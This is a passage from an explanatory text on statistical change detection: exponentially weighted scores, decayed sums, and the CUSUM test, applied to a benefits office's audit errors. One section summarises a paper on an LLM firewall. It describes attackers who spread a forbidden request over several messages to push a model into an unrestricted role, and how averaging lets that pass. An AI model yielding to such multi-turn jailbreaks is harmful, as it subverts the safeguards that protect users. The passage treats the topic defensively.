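| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 3.71% | 3 | never |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.33 | 2.99% | 4 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.23 | 2.68% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.16 | 2.48% | 6 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 0.07 | 2.21% | 12 | 24 |

A score with a half-life of one day detects a doubling of the risk fastest, but it will miss a rise to 3% unless an unlucky day pushes it over the limit. A half-life of ten weeks is slow for both. The rows have different false-alarm rates, since a score with a long half-life crosses a three-sigma limit less often. Lucas and Saccucci compare settings with equal false-alarm rates and find the same pattern. In their tables, the best γ for a shift of two standard deviations is about 0.64, with an average delay of 3.5 observations, and the best γ for a shift of one standard deviation is between 0.85 and 0.88. Choosing γ = 0.9 delays detection by less than a day if the risk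 doubles and is nearly the best choice if it rises by half. That delay seems acceptable, because nobody knows in advance how large the change will be.

Published recommendations are for somewhat shorter memories. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives a typical range for λ of 0.15 to 0.25, or γ between 0.75 and 0.85. Ross and colleagues cite a range of 0.1 to 0.3 and choose 0.2, a value Khan and Sadaoui also cite. These values are per step. If the benefits office used λ = 0.2 for single claims, each harmful error would raise the score by almost 20 points, and half of that rise would be gone after three claims. The score's standard deviation would be 4.7 points, more than twice the rise the office wants to detect. To get a half-life of 6.6 days at 200 claims a day, the office needs γ = 0.9995 per claim.

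The score also lags behind a gradual change. The average age of the information in it is γ/(1 − γ) steps, or nine days at γ = 0.9. If the error rate keeps climbing by 0.1 points a day, the score eventually trails the current rate by 0.9 points. The score is also slow to fall after a repair. If it has settled at 4% and the office restores the rate to 2%, the expected score remains above the limit for ten more days.

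Averaging weakens brief spikes the most. In the earlier example, with one day at 6% and one at 4%, the expected score reaches only 2.56%, below the limit. Shewhart's rule would catch this spike on its first day about three times in four, so it makes sense to run that rule alongside the score. *DreamGuard* (2026) handles a related problem in a safety filter for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The filter predicts the risk of each proposed action. It keeps an exponential average to capture weak evidence that persists, and a plain average over a recent window so that older evidence does not mask a temporary rise. It scores immediate hazards separately.

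A fast process needs a much shorter half-life than the benefits office does. *LEAD-Drift* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict failures of a network-monitoring service from measurements such as processor load. It smooths the predictions once a minute with λ = 2/(W + 1) and W = 5. This gives the score a half-life of 1.7 minutes and the same variance as a plain average of five independent measurements. The system sends an alert when the smoothed score reaches a threshold tuned on earlier data.

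The system detected every failure, on average 53.6 minutes in advance, so the roughly two-minute lag from smoothing mattered little. It also produced 0.81 false alerts a day in a simulation with about one failure a day. Hossain and Aljoby generated all the data themselves and caution that the results describe controlled conditions.

### Averages and sums

Many systems use a formula that looks almost the same but omits the factor 1 − γ:

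D_t = γD_(t−1) + x_t.

If the input is a constant r, this decayed sum settles where D = γD + r, at D = r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the input. As long as the office enters one daily share per day, the sum is ten times the score, so multiplying the limit by ten gives the same alarms.

If the office adds up errors instead of shares, the sum depends on the size of the audit as well as the risk. At baseline, the audit finds four errors a day in 200 claims, and the sum settles at 40. If the office starts checking 400 claims a day, the sum climbs to 80, as it would if the risk had doubled. Worse, a smaller audit can hide a real increase in risk. If the office halves the audit to 100 claims just as the risk doubles, the auditors still find four errors a day, and the sum stays at 40.

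The office solves this problem by keeping two decayed sums with the same γ, one for the errors found and one for the claims audited, and dividing the first by the second. If the number of audits is constant, this ratio equals the ordinary score after the start-up period. If it varies, each claim gets a weight that depends only on its age.

A plain sum is still the right quantity for some purposes. For example, an office that has to correct its recent mistakes may care how many there are, regardless of their share of the decisions.

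*Cascade-Aware Multi-Agent Routing* (Di Gioia, 2026) uses a decayed sum of each agent's past failures to choose which AI agents should work on a task. Each failure adds its severity (from 0 to 1) multiplied by a factor for the type of failure and by exp(−age/h). An agent that handles twice as many tasks with the same failure rate therefore gets twice the score.

The scheduler that ignored failure history made the better choice in 50.4% of 250 test scenarios, and a version that added the history but not the structure of the agents' network did so in 48.0%. Di Gioia concludes that failure history without structure is harmful, but the difference is only six scenarios, which chance could easily produce. The large gain came from adding information about the structure, which raised the figure to 87.2%, rather than from the decayed sum.

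### When no data arrive

A score can also fall because no new audits come in. Suppose the office's program multiplies the score by 0.9 every day and adds 0.1 times the share of errors found, using zero for that share on days when nobody audits. A day without audits then counts the same as a day without errors. If the auditors are away for two weeks, a score of 4% falls to 0.92%, less than half the normal risk, while 40 people a day continue to receive harmful decisions. When the auditors return, the expected score takes nine days to pass the limit again.

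The alternatives rest on different assumptions about what happens in the meantime.

| Rule for days without data | Score after 14 such days, starting from 4% | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last score | 4.00% | The risk has not changed |
| Fade towards the baseline | 2.46% | Trouble passes by itself |
| Fade towards zero | 0.92% | No data means no harm |

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use the middle rule for AI agents that write software. They add a decaying sum of past incidents to a baseline rate, so the estimate returns to the baseline after a long quiet period and goes no lower. On 78 held-out recorded sessions, this model predicted the timing of the 52 incidents better than one without a memory. It raised the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable a model made the observed events, by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). They call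 the analysis exploratory, and the incident labels are provisional.

An agent's risk can plausibly fade towards the baseline if its mistakes come in bursts. But a faulty software release in a benefits office keeps causing harm until someone repairs it, so the office should keep the last score instead of letting it decay, and display the date of the last audit next to it.

If the score measures trust instead of risk, letting it decay towards zero is the cautious choice. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) rates third-party add-ons for AI agents. An add-on's trust score is T0 × exp(−0.01t), where T0 is its value at the last update and t is the number of days since then. The score halves about every 69 days, and an update triggers a fresh assessment.

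An add-on needs a score of 0.75 for the highest of the four trust levels, so one with a perfect score loses that level after 29 days without an update. This may be too strict for small add-ons that are finished and work well. Lowering trust too soon is at least a cautious error, whereas a risk score that decays towards zero indicates less risk the longer a system goes unchecked.

### Irregular intervals

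If measurements arrive at uneven intervals, a fixed γ per measurement makes the score fade faster in busy periods than in quiet ones. The usual solution is to calculate the decay factor from the time Δt since the last measurement:

γ(Δt) = exp(−Δt/τ).

After time τ, a measurement keeps 1/e, or about 37%, of its weight. The half-life is τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. A daily factor of 0.9 corresponds to τ = 9.5 days and a half-life of 6.6 days. The formula is consistent, since decay over one day and then two more gives the same factor as decay over three days.

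People often confuse the half-life with the time constant τ. Di Gioia calls h a half-life, but in exp(−age/h) it is the time constant. Someone who wants a half-life of seven days and sets τ to 7 gets a half-life of 4.9 days and a noisier score.

A long gap also gives the next measurement more weight. If the last audit was three days ago instead of one, γ is 0.73, and today's share counts for 27% of the new score instead of 10%. This suits a quantity such as temperature, where one reading describes the present state well. But an audit of 200 claims has the same sampling noise whether the previous audit was one day ago or three, so a weight of 27% makes the score noisier after every such gap. The ratio of two decayed sums avoids this by weighting each audit by its number of claims as well as its age. The new audit then gets a weight of only 12%, and old audits still decay at the correct rate.

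### The starting value

On the first day there is no old score, so the office has to choose R_0. The obvious choice is the baseline of 2%, which Ross and colleagues also use in their derivation, although their pseudocode starts at zero.

Starting the score at zero biases it downwards. If the true risk is r, the expected score after t days is r(1 − γ^t), which for a risk of 2% is only 0.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the tenth. Dividing the score by 1 − γ^t removes the bias exactly and gives the weighted average of the measurements so far. The corrected score is noisy at first, with a standard deviation of 0.99 points on the first day, 0.33 on the tenth and close to 0.23 after about a month. Some programs start with the first measurement instead, which gives that day too much influence. If the first audit finds eight errors, it still adds almost a full point to the score a week later.

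Starting the score at the baseline assumes that the system was healthy when monitoring began, but new software may well have been faulty from its first day in service, and a repair after an alarm may have failed. Lucas and Saccucci therefore suggest a head start, such as a starting value halfway between the baseline and the limit. In their example with data that were off target from the beginning, the chart raised an alarm at the third observation with a head start and at the sixth without one. For the benefits office, starting at 2.34% means that an initial doubling is expected to raise an alarm on the third day instead of the fourth. If the system is healthy, the extra 0.34 points fade within a few weeks, but until then false alarms are more likely.

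Another remedy is to use the exact standard deviation for each day instead of its final value. The limit then starts at 2.30% and widens towards 2.68%. On the first day this test is the same as Shewhart's rule, because the score contains only one measurement. If the risk has been 4% from the start, the expected score passes the widening limit on the third day.

### The limit that an average cannot reach

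A weighted average can never exceed the largest value that goes into it. Suppose the office's management can tolerate at most 5% harmful errors and asks for an alarm when the score passes 5%. If the error rate then doubles permanently to 4%, the score settles around 4%. Its standard deviation at that level is 0.32 percentage points, so it exceeds 5% on roughly one day in a thousand. The alarm will probably take years to go off, and each year about 7,300 additional people will receive a harmful decision.

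Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, calls this the weighted average ceiling. Corll describes a firewall that scans messages on their way to a language model. Some attackers spread a forbidden request over several messages, so the firewall has to score whole conversations. It gives each message a risk between 0 and 1 based on the suspicious phrases in it. A natural next step is to average these values, with more weight on later messages, and to block the conversation if the average reaches 0.7.

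Corll proves that if every message has the same risk s, the weighted average is s however long the conversation lasts, because multiplying s by the sum of the weights and dividing by that sum gives s. The convergence proof for the time-decayed score implies the same thing, since a score that starts at r and is updated only with messages of risk r stays at r. In Corll's example, an attacker tries in each of four messages to make the model adopt an unrestricted role. Each message scores 0.5, so the average is 0.5, and the firewall lets the conversation through.

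Corll adds, mistakenly, that this conversation scores the same as one with a single suspicious message among harmless ones. With the paper's weights, three harmless messages followed by one at 0.5 have an average of 0.17. The average therefore does distinguish persistent attempts from isolated ones, and a threshold of 0.3 would separate these two cases. The 0.7 threshold fails because it is higher than the value of any message.

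The proposed replacement starts with the highest risk of any single message. It adds 0.45 times the share of messages with a suspicious phrase, 0.15 for each additional type of phrase, and bonuses for rising risk and repeated attempts. The four messages at 0.5 then score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the firewall blocks the conversation. Despite its name, the formula accumulates little, because the share of suspicious messages is itself an average. Four suspicious messages out of four give the same result as twenty out of twenty unless a bonus applies.

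Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of the 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly blocked 121 of the 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). The harmless conversations were mostly real chats with ChatGPT.

The attacks are synthetic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in a collection of hostile prompts, following recipes such as repeating one type of phrase, combining several types, or raising the risk after a harmless opening. The formula gives higher scores to these same patterns, so the detection rate shows that it detects the patterns it was designed to detect. It caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, which use innocent wording. Corll reports this but excludes those attacks from the main result because phrase matching cannot detect them.

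The false-alarm rate is more credible, but the share of blocked conversations that are harmless also depends on how common attacks are. In the test, attacks made up 5.5% of conversations, and about four in five blocked conversations were attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 93% of the blocked ones would be harmless.

The ceiling is a serious problem when the average is used as an alarm, but matters much less when it is used as an estimate. If 4% of decisions are harmful errors, the score should be 4% and should not keep climbing. At 1,000 decisions a day, that score means 40 people a day are receiving harmful decisions. A cumulative score can't be converted this way, because a large rise last week and a small one that began in spring can produce the same value.

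The example goes wrong by using one limit for two purposes. The 5% limit is the most risk that management will tolerate, but an alarm for detecting a change has to be set just above the score's normal fluctuations, which for this audit means 2.68%. The lower limit makes smaller rises detectable, but permanent rises to a level below it can still take a long time to detect. After a permanent rise to 2.5%, the expected score never reaches 2.68%, but noise carries the score over the limit on about one day in four, so an alarm comes fairly soon. At 2.2%, this happens on only about one day in fifty, so the wait is much longer. The expected score levels off however long a small rise lasts, whereas a CUSUM statistic keeps climbing, on average, for as long as the risk stays above the test's reference value.

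## Testing for a change with CUSUM

The test needs a statistic that keeps climbing during a small, lasting rise in harmful errors but stays low while the system performs at its accepted level. A plain total of harmful errors doesn't stay low, because it grows by four a day even at baseline. Page proposed a solution in *Biometrika* in 1954: give each observation a score that is negative on average while quality is acceptable and positive on average once it has worsened, then add up the scores. Statisticians now usually derive these scores from a likelihood ratio, which also determines how much each error counts.

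### The evidence in one audited claim

Suppose the office wants to compare two explanations of its audit results. Either the error rate is still at the baseline p0 = 2%, or it has risen to p1 = 4%. A harmful error is twice as probable under the raised rate, since 0.04/0.02 = 2. A correct decision is slightly less probable, since 0.96/0.98 = 0.98. The logarithms of these ratios are the log-likelihood ratios:

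- a harmful error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- a correct decision subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

One error therefore counts as much as about 34 correct decisions. Correct decisions are common under both rates, so each one is only weak evidence of which rate is true.

The office can add these numbers because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If an audit finds nine errors and 191 correct decisions, the evidence is 9 × 0.693 − 191 × 0.0206 = 2.30. Since e^2.30 is about 10, that result is about ten times as probable at a 4% error rate as at 2%. A day with five errors gives −0.56, so it is a little more than half as probable at 4% as at 2%.

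On an average baseline day, the audit finds four errors and the sum falls by 1.27. After the error rate doubles, the audit finds eight on average and the sum rises by 1.59 a day. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that for any two distinct distributions, the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it. A change can therefore be detected by checking whether the sum has started to rise.

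### Why the sum stops at zero

Without a floor, a long healthy period would delay the alarm. After a year at baseline, the total would be about −463. If the error rate then doubled, the total would take 292 days to climb back to zero, and in that time about 5,840 additional people would receive a harmful decision. Last year's good record has no bearing on whether the system has just broken, so it shouldn't offset new errors.

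Page's remedy is to measure how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. When the total reaches a new low, this distance is zero. Otherwise it changes by the latest evidence. The office therefore doesn't have to store the old totals, and can update a single number:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + evidence at t).

The same number results from testing every possible change time at once. If the change began on day j, the evidence for it is the sum of the daily evidence from day j to today. The office doesn't know j, so it could compute this sum for every possible starting day and keep the largest, or zero if all of them are negative. For a change that began before today, the sum is its total through yesterday plus today's evidence. The office can therefore add today's evidence to yesterday's result and replace the total with zero if it is negative. If yesterday's result was zero, the strongest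 candidate is a change that began today. The formula does this with one addition a day, which after three years of monitoring replaces more than a thousand separate tests.

CUSUM amounts to a series of sequential probability ratio tests, an older method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In Wald's test, the analyst adds up the same evidence until the sum reaches an upper limit, which means accepting the raised rate, or a lower limit, which means accepting the baseline. Someone who monitors a system never wants to accept the baseline for good, so CUSUM starts a new test each time the sum falls to zero.

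### Ten days by hand

The next table applies the formula to the audit counts from the step example, in which the error rate doubles on day 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors found | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Evidence that day | −1.98 | −0.56 | −1.27 | 0.16 | 2.30 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 4.44 |
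| Total without a floor | −1.98 | −2.54 | −3.81 | −3.65 | −1.35 | −0.48 | −1.03 | 1.27 | 2.86 | 7.30 |
| CUSUM statistic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 2.46 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 5.08 | 6.66 | 11.10 |

For now, let the alarm threshold h be 5, which keeps false alarms at least 148 days apart on average. The CUSUM statistic passes this threshold on day 8. On the same counts, the time-decayed score passed its limit on day 9, and Shewhart's rule gave an alarm on day 10. Without the floor, the total would not have passed 5 until day 10, even though there were only three healthy days.

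On day 7, the audit happened to find only five errors, although the error rate had already doubled. This lowered the CUSUM statistic from 3.33 to 2.78, so it still reflected most of the earlier evidence.

The calculation also gives an estimate of when the trouble began. On day 8, the evidence for each possible starting day is as follows.

| Change began on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
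| Evidence by day 8 | 1.27 | 3.25 | 3.81 | 5.08 | 4.92 | 2.62 | 1.75 | 2.30 |

Day 4, the true date of the change, has the largest value. Day 5 is almost as well supported, so someone looking for the cause should check what happened on both days. In general, the best estimate of the date is the day after the statistic was last zero.

If the auditors enter results one by one, the office can update the statistic after every claim instead of once a day. It then resets the sum to zero whenever a claim would take it below zero, so the value at closing time is never lower than in the daily version and is sometimes a little higher.

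### Adding x_t − k

The evidence from one claim has a simpler form. With x = 1 for a harmful error and x = 0 otherwise, it is

x ln(p1/p0) + (1 − x) ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

Collecting the terms that contain x turns this into w(x − k), where w is a constant weight and k is the reference value. For the office, w = 0.714 and k = 0.0289, or 2.89%. Since w only changes the scale, the office can leave it out, add x − k for each claim, and divide the alarm threshold of 5 by w to get 7.0 errors. An auditor could do the daily calculation on paper by taking the number of errors found, subtracting 200 × 0.0289 = 5.78, adding the result to yesterday's value, and replacing a negative result with zero.

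Statisticians call this version the Bernoulli CUSUM, after their name for a variable with two possible values. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) takes it in the x − k form from Marion Reynolds and Zachary Stoumbos, who published it in 1999. Its first major use outside the factory was in surgery, according to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026). Stefan Steiner and colleagues tracked whether a surgeon's death rate had moved away from an acceptable baseline. (Patients differ in how ill they are, which calls for a risk-adjusted version.)

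Counts and averages lead to the same form. An office that counts daily complaints, without a fixed number of cases, can use the Poisson distribution. The evidence from a count x for a rise in the mean from μ0 to μ1 is then x ln(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0). For a Gaussian average x with standard deviation σ, the squared terms in x cancel, leaving ((μ1 − μ0)/σ²)(x − (μ0 + μ1)/2).

| Risk signal x | Weight w | Reference value k | k for the doubling |
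|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, rate p0 to p1 | ln[p1(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p1))] | ln[(1 − p0)/(1 − p1)]/w | 2.89% |
| Count, mean μ0 to μ1 | ln(μ1/μ0) | (μ1 − μ0)/w | 5.77 errors a day |
| Gaussian average, mean μ0 to μ1 | (μ1 − μ0)/σ² | (μ0 + μ1)/2 | 3.00% |

All three belong to a family of distributions whose likelihood ratio has the form exp(θx − b(θ)), where θ measures the size of the change and b is a function that depends on the distribution. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) uses this form in a review of the theory. The logarithm of the ratio is θx − b(θ), so w is θ and k is b(θ)/θ. In every case, k lies between the normal level and the raised level.

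The three values of k in the table are nearly the same, but the weights differ more. For a day with 12 errors, the exact evidence is 4.44, while the Gaussian formula with the baseline's standard deviation gives 6.12. The Gaussian value is higher because a normal curve understates how often a healthy system produces a high count by chance. An office that uses the Gaussian form for rare errors should not reuse a threshold set for the exact form.

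Working claim by claim also allows audits to vary in size. After an audit of only 50 claims, the office subtracts 50 × 0.0289 = 1.44 errors instead of 5.78. If the office audits no claims, the statistic stays the same.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM to be easy to run and to perform well, but did not prove that it was the best possible rule. Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, took the first step towards such a proof in 1971.

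No rule has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so Lorden judged each rule by its worst case. A rule's worst-case delay is its average delay when the time of change and the observations before it are those that make this average longest. The best rule has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules whose average run length to false alarm is at least A.

CUSUM's detection delay is longest when the statistic is at zero as the change occurs, whatever happened before. The statistic can't fall below zero, and any positive value puts it closer to the alarm threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that anyone can therefore estimate the worst-case delay by simulating a system that is faulty from the first observation.

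Lorden proved that CUSUM with h = ln A has an ARL0 of at least A. While the system is healthy, the evidence that a change began on a given day has at most an e^(−h), or 1/A, chance of ever reaching h. Lorden showed that a rule which starts such a test every day must then run for at least A observations, on average, before a false alarm. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees the benefits office an average of at least e^5, or 148, days before a false alarm, and the true figure is considerably higher.

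Lorden's other result concerns the delay. As A grows without limit, the worst-case delay of CUSUM approaches

ln A / I,

where I is the average evidence per observation after the change, and no other rule with the same ARL0 can do better by more than a vanishing fraction. For the office, I is 1.59 a day, which gives 5/1.59 = 3.2 days. The actual average is nearer to four, because the formula is only accurate for large A.

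In 1986, George Moustakides removed the restriction to large A. He proved that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay for any required A of at least one, provided that the threshold makes its ARL0 equal to A. With yes-or-no data, the statistic moves in fixed steps, so ARL0 can take only certain values and is hard to match to an A chosen in advance. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence* therefore uses the smallest achievable value above its target of 500. The theorem still applies when A is set to the ARL0 that the threshold achieves.

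Both theorems rest on the same assumptions:

- the observations are independent
- they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it
- there is a single abrupt change, at an unknown time, and it lasts until the alarm

A real benefits office violates all of these assumptions to some degree. It has only an estimate of the 2% baseline and can't know in advance that the rate will rise to exactly 4%. Difficult batches of claims make neighbouring days similar, and some changes are gradual or temporary.

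The independence assumption is the easiest to relax in theory. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a version of CUSUM remains optimal for large A with dependent data, under conditions that *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) restates. This version requires a model of the dependence, since each new observation has to be evaluated given the earlier ones. Lai's result doesn't justify adding 0.693 and −0.0206 as if the claims were independent.

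Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's worst-case criterion somewhat pessimistic, because the history before a change is rarely the worst possible. Moshe Pollak proposed averaging over that history and taking the worst case only over the time of the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a rival to CUSUM, does very well by this measure. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. In a 2009 comparison cited by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, CUSUM was faster when the change came soon after monitoring began, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when it came late. Changes arguably tend to come late in a system that passed its tests. Still, CUSUM's guarantee holds for any history, and its single running sum is easier to explain to the people who must act on it.

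### When the rise is larger or smaller than expected

The office has to choose p1 before it knows how bad a future fault will be. For a given p1, the statistic climbs on average whenever the true rate is above k, and it climbs faster the further the rate is above k. The table shows the average daily change in the statistic for two choices of p1. The last column shows the change for a CUSUM tuned to the true rate, which gives the fastest possible climb. The columns are comparable because the same threshold gives the same guarantee against false alarms in each.

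| True error rate | Tuned to 4% (k = 2.89%) | Tuned to 3% (k = 2.47%) | Tuned to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −0.56 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 3% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4% | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| 6% | 4.44 | 2.94 | 5.35 |

A statistic tuned to 4% still detects a larger rise quickly. At 6%, it climbs at 83% of the best possible speed, and the alarm comes within a day or two. Smaller rises take longer to detect. At 3%, the statistic climbs at only 36% of the best possible speed, and the alarm takes roughly two weeks. At 2.5%, it falls on average even though the system has become worse. Only a run of unlucky audits can then set off the alarm, which takes around two months on average.

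The time-decayed score would probably catch a rise to 2.5% sooner, so CUSUM's advantage with small, lasting rises exists only above k.

Tuning to 3% looks like the better choice, because the statistic climbs almost three times as fast after a rise to 3% and loses only a fifth of its speed if the rate doubles. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, prove more generally that if the raised rate lies somewhere in a known interval, tuning to the lower end gives the best worst-case delay for large A. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) applies the same idea to sets of possible distributions, and tunes CUSUM to the least favourable pair. In both cases, CUSUM responds more slowly to easily detected changes than it would if it were tuned to them.

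The sensible choice for p1 is the smallest rise that the office would act on. If p1 is too close to the baseline, the CUSUM responds slowly to larger rises. A CUSUM tuned to 2.1%, for example, would climb by only 0.19 a day if the rate doubled, about an eighth of the best speed.

### Counters of successes and failures

Many systems use something like a CUSUM without anyone having chosen p1. Zhou and colleagues study AI agents that answer questions in several steps and store the finished solution for reuse. A stored solution, which they call a memory, saves time until the facts behind it change, and then it gives stale answers. Designers commonly keep a counter that moves one way when an answer turns out right and the other way when it turns out wrong, and they retire the memory when the counter reaches a limit.

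Suppose such a counter adds 1 for each failure, subtracts 1 for each success, and never falls below zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that every clipped counter like this, whatever its weights, is exactly a CUSUM for one particular change, provided that its score is negative on average while the memory is healthy. They find this change by solving for the positive number θ0 that makes the average of e^(θ0 × score) equal 1 under the healthy failure rate. Multiplying the scores by θ0 turns them into log-likelihood ratios, which determine the raised failure rate that the counter tests for.

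With equal weights and a healthy failure rate of 5%, the raised rate is 95%, so the counter is the best possible detector for a memory that goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. Few designers are likely to have intended this. Equal weights also set the reference value k to 50%, so the counter still drifts towards zero if the failure rate rises but stays below 50%.

The time such a counter takes to raise an alarm depends on its average score after the change. The table lists the three cases, where A is again ARL0.

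| Average score after the change | Delay grows with | Equal weights, 5% healthy failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | ln A | New failure rate above 50% |
| Zero | (ln A)² | Exactly 50% |
| Negative | A power of A | Between 5% and 50% |

The height of the threshold explains all three. To make false alarms rarer, the designer has to raise the threshold in proportion to ln A. A counter that climbs steadily reaches the threshold in time proportional to its height. A counter without a trend moves like a random walk, which takes about four times as long to reach a threshold twice as high. If the trend is downward, the counter reaches the threshold only through a rare run of failures, and the probability of such a run shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. A also grows exponentially with the threshold, so the delay becomes a power of A.

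The same pattern appears when the benefits office tunes its CUSUM to detect a rate of 4% but the rate rises only to 2.5%. The delay then grows roughly as A^0.41, so making false alarms ten times rarer multiplies the delay by about 2.5. If the rate instead doubles to 4%, the same reduction in false alarms adds about a day and a half to the delay.

Zhou and colleagues consider a memory whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, perhaps because an edit affected only some of the questions it answers. The power is then 0.373. Under the likelihood ratio, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success, because ln(0.25/0.05) is 6.8 times the size of ln(0.75/0.95). After the change, the average score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 with equal weights and 7 × 0.25 − 0.75 = +1 with weights of +7 for a failure and −1 for a success.

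| False retirement about once in | Delay with equal weights | Delay with weights +7 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 uses | 232 uses | 41 uses |
| 3 million uses | 716 uses | 54 uses |

Making false retirements about 19 times rarer triples the delay of the equal-weight counter, but adds only 13 uses to the other.

A 2016 theorem by Jingxian Wu and Jing Yang states that the average delay is infinite when the trend is downward. Zhou and colleagues argue that its proof contains an error, and a simple check supports them. With a threshold of 4, four failures in a row always retire the memory. At a failure rate of 25%, such a run eventually occurs, so the average delay must be finite.

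Without Page's floor, a memory may stay in use forever, because the votes it earned while it was good can outweigh later bad ones. Two published agent systems, ExpeL and ACE, have no such floor. ExpeL starts each memory's count at 2, adds or subtracts votes, and deletes the memory when the count reaches zero. ACE flags a memory once harmful votes equal or outnumber helpful ones. Zhou and colleagues calculate that after a rise from 5% to 25%, an ExpeL-style counter has at least an 89% chance of never deleting the stale memory, and an ACE-style counter has at least a 50% chance of never flagging it.

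The researchers compared both counters with CUSUM on multi-step questions about a knowledge base. They wrote 18,000 questions from 300 templates, edited the underlying facts in three sequences of 24 edits, and ran streams of 200,000 queries with five open language models. They audited a random 10% of the queries. To isolate the detector's effect, they tested each rule on the same audits in 156 cases where a trusted memory had gone stale.

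| Rule | Stale memories still in service at the end | Average delay, capped at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL- and ACE-style counters | 47% to 50% | about 4,000 uses |
| CUSUM with weights set for each memory | 2% | 67 uses |

Each stale memory produced about 1,350 stale answers under the counters and 38.5 under CUSUM. In full runs, the counters served 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the proposed system, even when that system was not notified of any edits. This difference is not due to the detector alone, because the proposed system also requires evidence that each memory is reliable before using it. On programming tasks, the counters served 35 to 73 times as many stale answers.

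Most of the damage in the isolated test probably comes from the missing floor rather than the equal weights. The memories in these data were almost completely stale, with average failure rates of 75% to 90%. In that range, an equal-weight counter with a floor detects the change, although CUSUM needed 3.7 to 6.1 times fewer uses. On 217 partly stale memories, where the theory predicts that equal weights do worst, the counter with a floor needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best fixed weights. The factors in the worked example are much larger, at 6 and 13, but that example assumes extremely rare false retirements.

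Retiring memories sooner also doesn't always improve accuracy. In a test using real changes to Wikidata facts between 1992 and 2016, the typical edit affected about 3% of a template's answers a year. The counters left 84% of stale memories in service, against 37% for CUSUM, yet their overall accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than that of a cautious version of the proposed system. Using a slightly outdated memory can still be better than having a weak model work out the answer again.

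The tests were also limited in that the models had at most 8 billion parameters, an exact checker graded every audited answer, and the researchers replaced the votes that language models cast in ExpeL and ACE with one vote per checked answer. The researchers disclose that AI assistants helped draft the proofs and code. However, the main result on clipped counters is easy to verify by hand, and it applies to any dashboard that turns red once failures outnumber successes by a certain amount.

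### Ramps and spikes

During a gradual rise, the CUSUM statistic doesn't start to climb until the rate passes k. In the earlier ramp, the rate rises by 0.4 percentage points a day from day 4 until it reaches 4%. With p1 = 4%, the average evidence is still negative on days 4 and 5, when the rates are 2.4% and 2.8%. The expected statistic grows from day 6 and passes 5 on day 10. If the rate instead jumps to 4% on day 4, the expected statistic passes 5 on day 7.

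A spike in the error rate triggers an alarm only if it is large or lasts long enough. One day at a 10% error rate produces 20 errors in the audit on average and adds about 10 to the statistic, which almost always triggers an alarm the same day. One day at 4% adds about 1.6, and two normal days cancel that increase.

The earlier example, with one day at 6% and the next at 4%, falls between these extremes. The two days add an average of 4.44 and then 1.59 to the statistic, so its expected value reaches 6.03 on the second day and passes the threshold, while the time-decayed score stayed below its limit. Shewhart's rule is still quicker here, because it needs ten errors in one day to signal, while a CUSUM statistic that starts the day at zero needs 13.

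After one day at 10%, the statistic takes about eight normal days to return to zero. For several of those days it stays above the threshold, although the risk is back to normal. A second disturbance before it reaches zero would raise it from a higher starting point.

Lorden's and Moustakides's theorems assume that the change lasts until the alarm, so they don't cover spikes. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that a short average delay may be the wrong goal for a change of limited length, since an alarm after the change has ended may be useless. The probability of an alarm while the change lasts is a better measure in such cases.

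CUSUM can miss spikes that recur. Suppose that a data feed fails every Monday, and the error rate is 6% on that day and 2% on the other six. Monday adds 4.44 to the statistic on average, but the rest of the week would subtract 7.6, so the statistic is usually back at zero before the next failure. The average rate over the week is 2.57%, which is below k, yet about 2,100 additional people a year would receive a harmful decision. A separate CUSUM for Mondays would usually give an alarm after one or two failures, because the error rate in that series would be a steady 6%.

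## Choosing the alarm threshold

The examples so far have used an alarm threshold of 5 without much justification. An office that has to defend its threshold can work it out in four steps:

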